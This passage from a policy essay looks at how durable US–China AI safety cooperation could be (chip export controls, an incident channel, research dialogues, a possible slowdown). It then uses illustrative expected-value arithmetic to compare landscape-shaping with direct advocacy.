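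China can get around the controls in two broad ways. It can make its own chips, which was already its aim but became more urgent under the controls, and it can get more out of the chips it has. The cheap and capable DeepSeek-R1 was an early sign of progress on efficiency. Both take money and effort, and China would presumably prefer to have American chips too. But the longer the controls last, the more China will have invested in doing without American chips, so America's leverage is likely to shrink.

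Washington could instead offer to relax the chip export controls in exchange for restraint. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University quoted by TAG24, would keep chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Sheehan also opposes the trade, because safety is a complicated and changing problem that a government will not solve as a half-hearted concession. This reason is convincing for work that needs skill and commitment, such as designing tests. It is weaker for restraint that outsiders can measure, such as a limit on the number of chips in a data centre, because a government can comply without believing in the limit, as long as inspectors can check.

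#### What would last

A channel for reporting incidents has a good chance of lasting, because it takes little to run and neither side wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. But a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing incident, and the channel can't prevent anything if it isn't used. Official contacts have also lapsed before. According to The Korea Times, government talks on AI safety stopped for two years before the present round.

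Contacts between American and Chinese researchers have survived better than the two governments' cooperation on climate change, which depended on leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew his. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. The dialogue has held twelve rounds since 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president, and has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Private foundations pay for it, so no government can end it by withdrawing money. The essay concedes that such work seldom reaches American policymakers, so this durable form of cooperation has little influence on policy.

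A slowdown would be much harder to keep in place. The first country to break it could expect to gain, and each would feel the fear of falling behind that has driven states to adopt new technology for two centuries. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to highly advanced AI. Verification could change this, but the methods that would best protect each side's secrets still need years of research.

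#### Time and side effects

The dialogue's first session took place four months after the agreement to open it, and led to an incident channel and a promise of more talks. If Amodei's warning of a serious danger within 6 to 12 months is roughly right, a slowdown negotiated at this pace would come too late, but better tests inside each country might come in time. If the danger is ten years away, the same talks could be a reasonable start.

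The effects of pressure are also hard to predict. Chip controls preserve America's lead, and in Gan's model a lead in computing power gives inspectors more time to catch cheating. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a clear lead can push the trailing country into a reckless attempt to catch up. The controls could support an agreement or make one impossible, depending on how much China's leaders fear a catastrophe.

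Talks carry a smaller risk of the same kind. According to The Korea Times, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, describes former American officials who favour the talks because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is a good one to use in Washington, but it is also the most likely to put Beijing off the talks.

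The incident channel and the exchange of safety methods therefore have fairly good prospects, but a slowdown does not, mainly because nobody yet has a way to make it last. For those who want a slowdown, the more promising work is to improve verification and to persuade the two leaders, neither of whom welcomed Amodei's proposal.

### Comparing expected results

Tests of this kind can rule out a hopeless plan, but choosing between two plans that each have some chance of working requires rough estimates. The figures below are invented to show the method, and they assume that the two approaches cost the same and aim at the same outcome.

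| | Landscape-shaping | Direct advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of achieving the change | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the change lasts | 80% | 20% |
| **Chance of a lasting change** | **8%** | **6%** |
| The choice reverses if the chance of achieving it | falls below 7.5% | rises above 40% |
| The choice reverses if the chance of lasting | falls below 60% | rises above 27% |

Landscape-shaping comes out ahead even though it is only a third as likely to achieve anything. But the difference between a 10 percent and a 7 percent chance of success is enough to reverse the choice, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right for a given plan.

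The calculation also assumes that a change that lapses is worth nothing. Let *v* be the value of a temporary change as a share of the value of a lasting one. Landscape-shaping is then worth 10% × (80% + 20% × *v*) and advocacy is worth 30% × (20% + 80% × *v*). The two are equal when *v* is one eleventh, or about 9 percent, and advocacy is better when *v* is higher. *v* could be well above 9 percent if a two-year pause would give researchers time to solve most of the problem, but it might be close to zero if the danger would return when the pause ended. People who disagree about which approach is better may therefore be disagreeing about how much a temporary change is worth.

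Delay matters in a similar way. If landscape-shaping takes four years, advocacy takes one, and the danger has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, landscape-shaping's 8 percent falls to 3.3 percent and advocacy's 6 percent falls to 4.8 percent. Even without these delays, landscape-shaping loses its advantage if it has more than a 2 percent chance of backfiring and doing lasting harm as large as the good it might do.

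Each figure should also measure the difference the reformer makes. If governments have a 9 percent chance of passing a measure without the reformer's help and 10 percent with it, the reformer's work adds one percentage point, or 0.8 of a point after allowing for durability. The same effort might add more to a neglected campaign, even one with a lower chance of success.

#### When to do both

If changing incentives has an 8 percent chance of producing a lasting change, direct advocacy has a 6 percent chance, and neither affects the other, fully funding both gives a 13.5 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.92 × 0.94). If the budget can fully fund only one, whether to split it depends on how likely each approach is to succeed with half the money. If half the money gives half the chance of success, splitting the budget gives 6.9 percent, which is worse than the 8 percent from spending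 everything on changing incentives. If half the money gives 70 percent of the chance, because the first efforts achieve the most, splitting gives 9.6 percent, which is better.

Combining the two approaches brings the larger gain, because one can make up for the other's weakness. Suppose advocates who win a promise take the opportunity to add inspections or a trade rule, and this raises the promise's chance of lasting from 20 percent to 50 percent. The campaign's overall chance of a lasting result is then 15 percent, nearly twice that of changing incentives alone. Britain followed this order in opposing the slave trade, when moral conviction at home led to naval pressure abroad.

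Doing both can also do harm, but only if one effort severely interferes with the other. Suppose a loud public campaign frightens off officials whom a quieter effort needs, cutting the quiet effort's chance of success from 10 to 2 percent. Together, the two would have a 7.5 percent chance of achieving a lasting change, slightly less than the quiet effort would have alone. With these figures, adding the campaign is a mistake only if it cuts the quiet effort's chance of success below about 2.7 percent. A campaign that won votes in Washington by presenting safety rules as a way to beat China could do that much damage to talks with Beijing, since it would confirm what Chinese officials already suspect.
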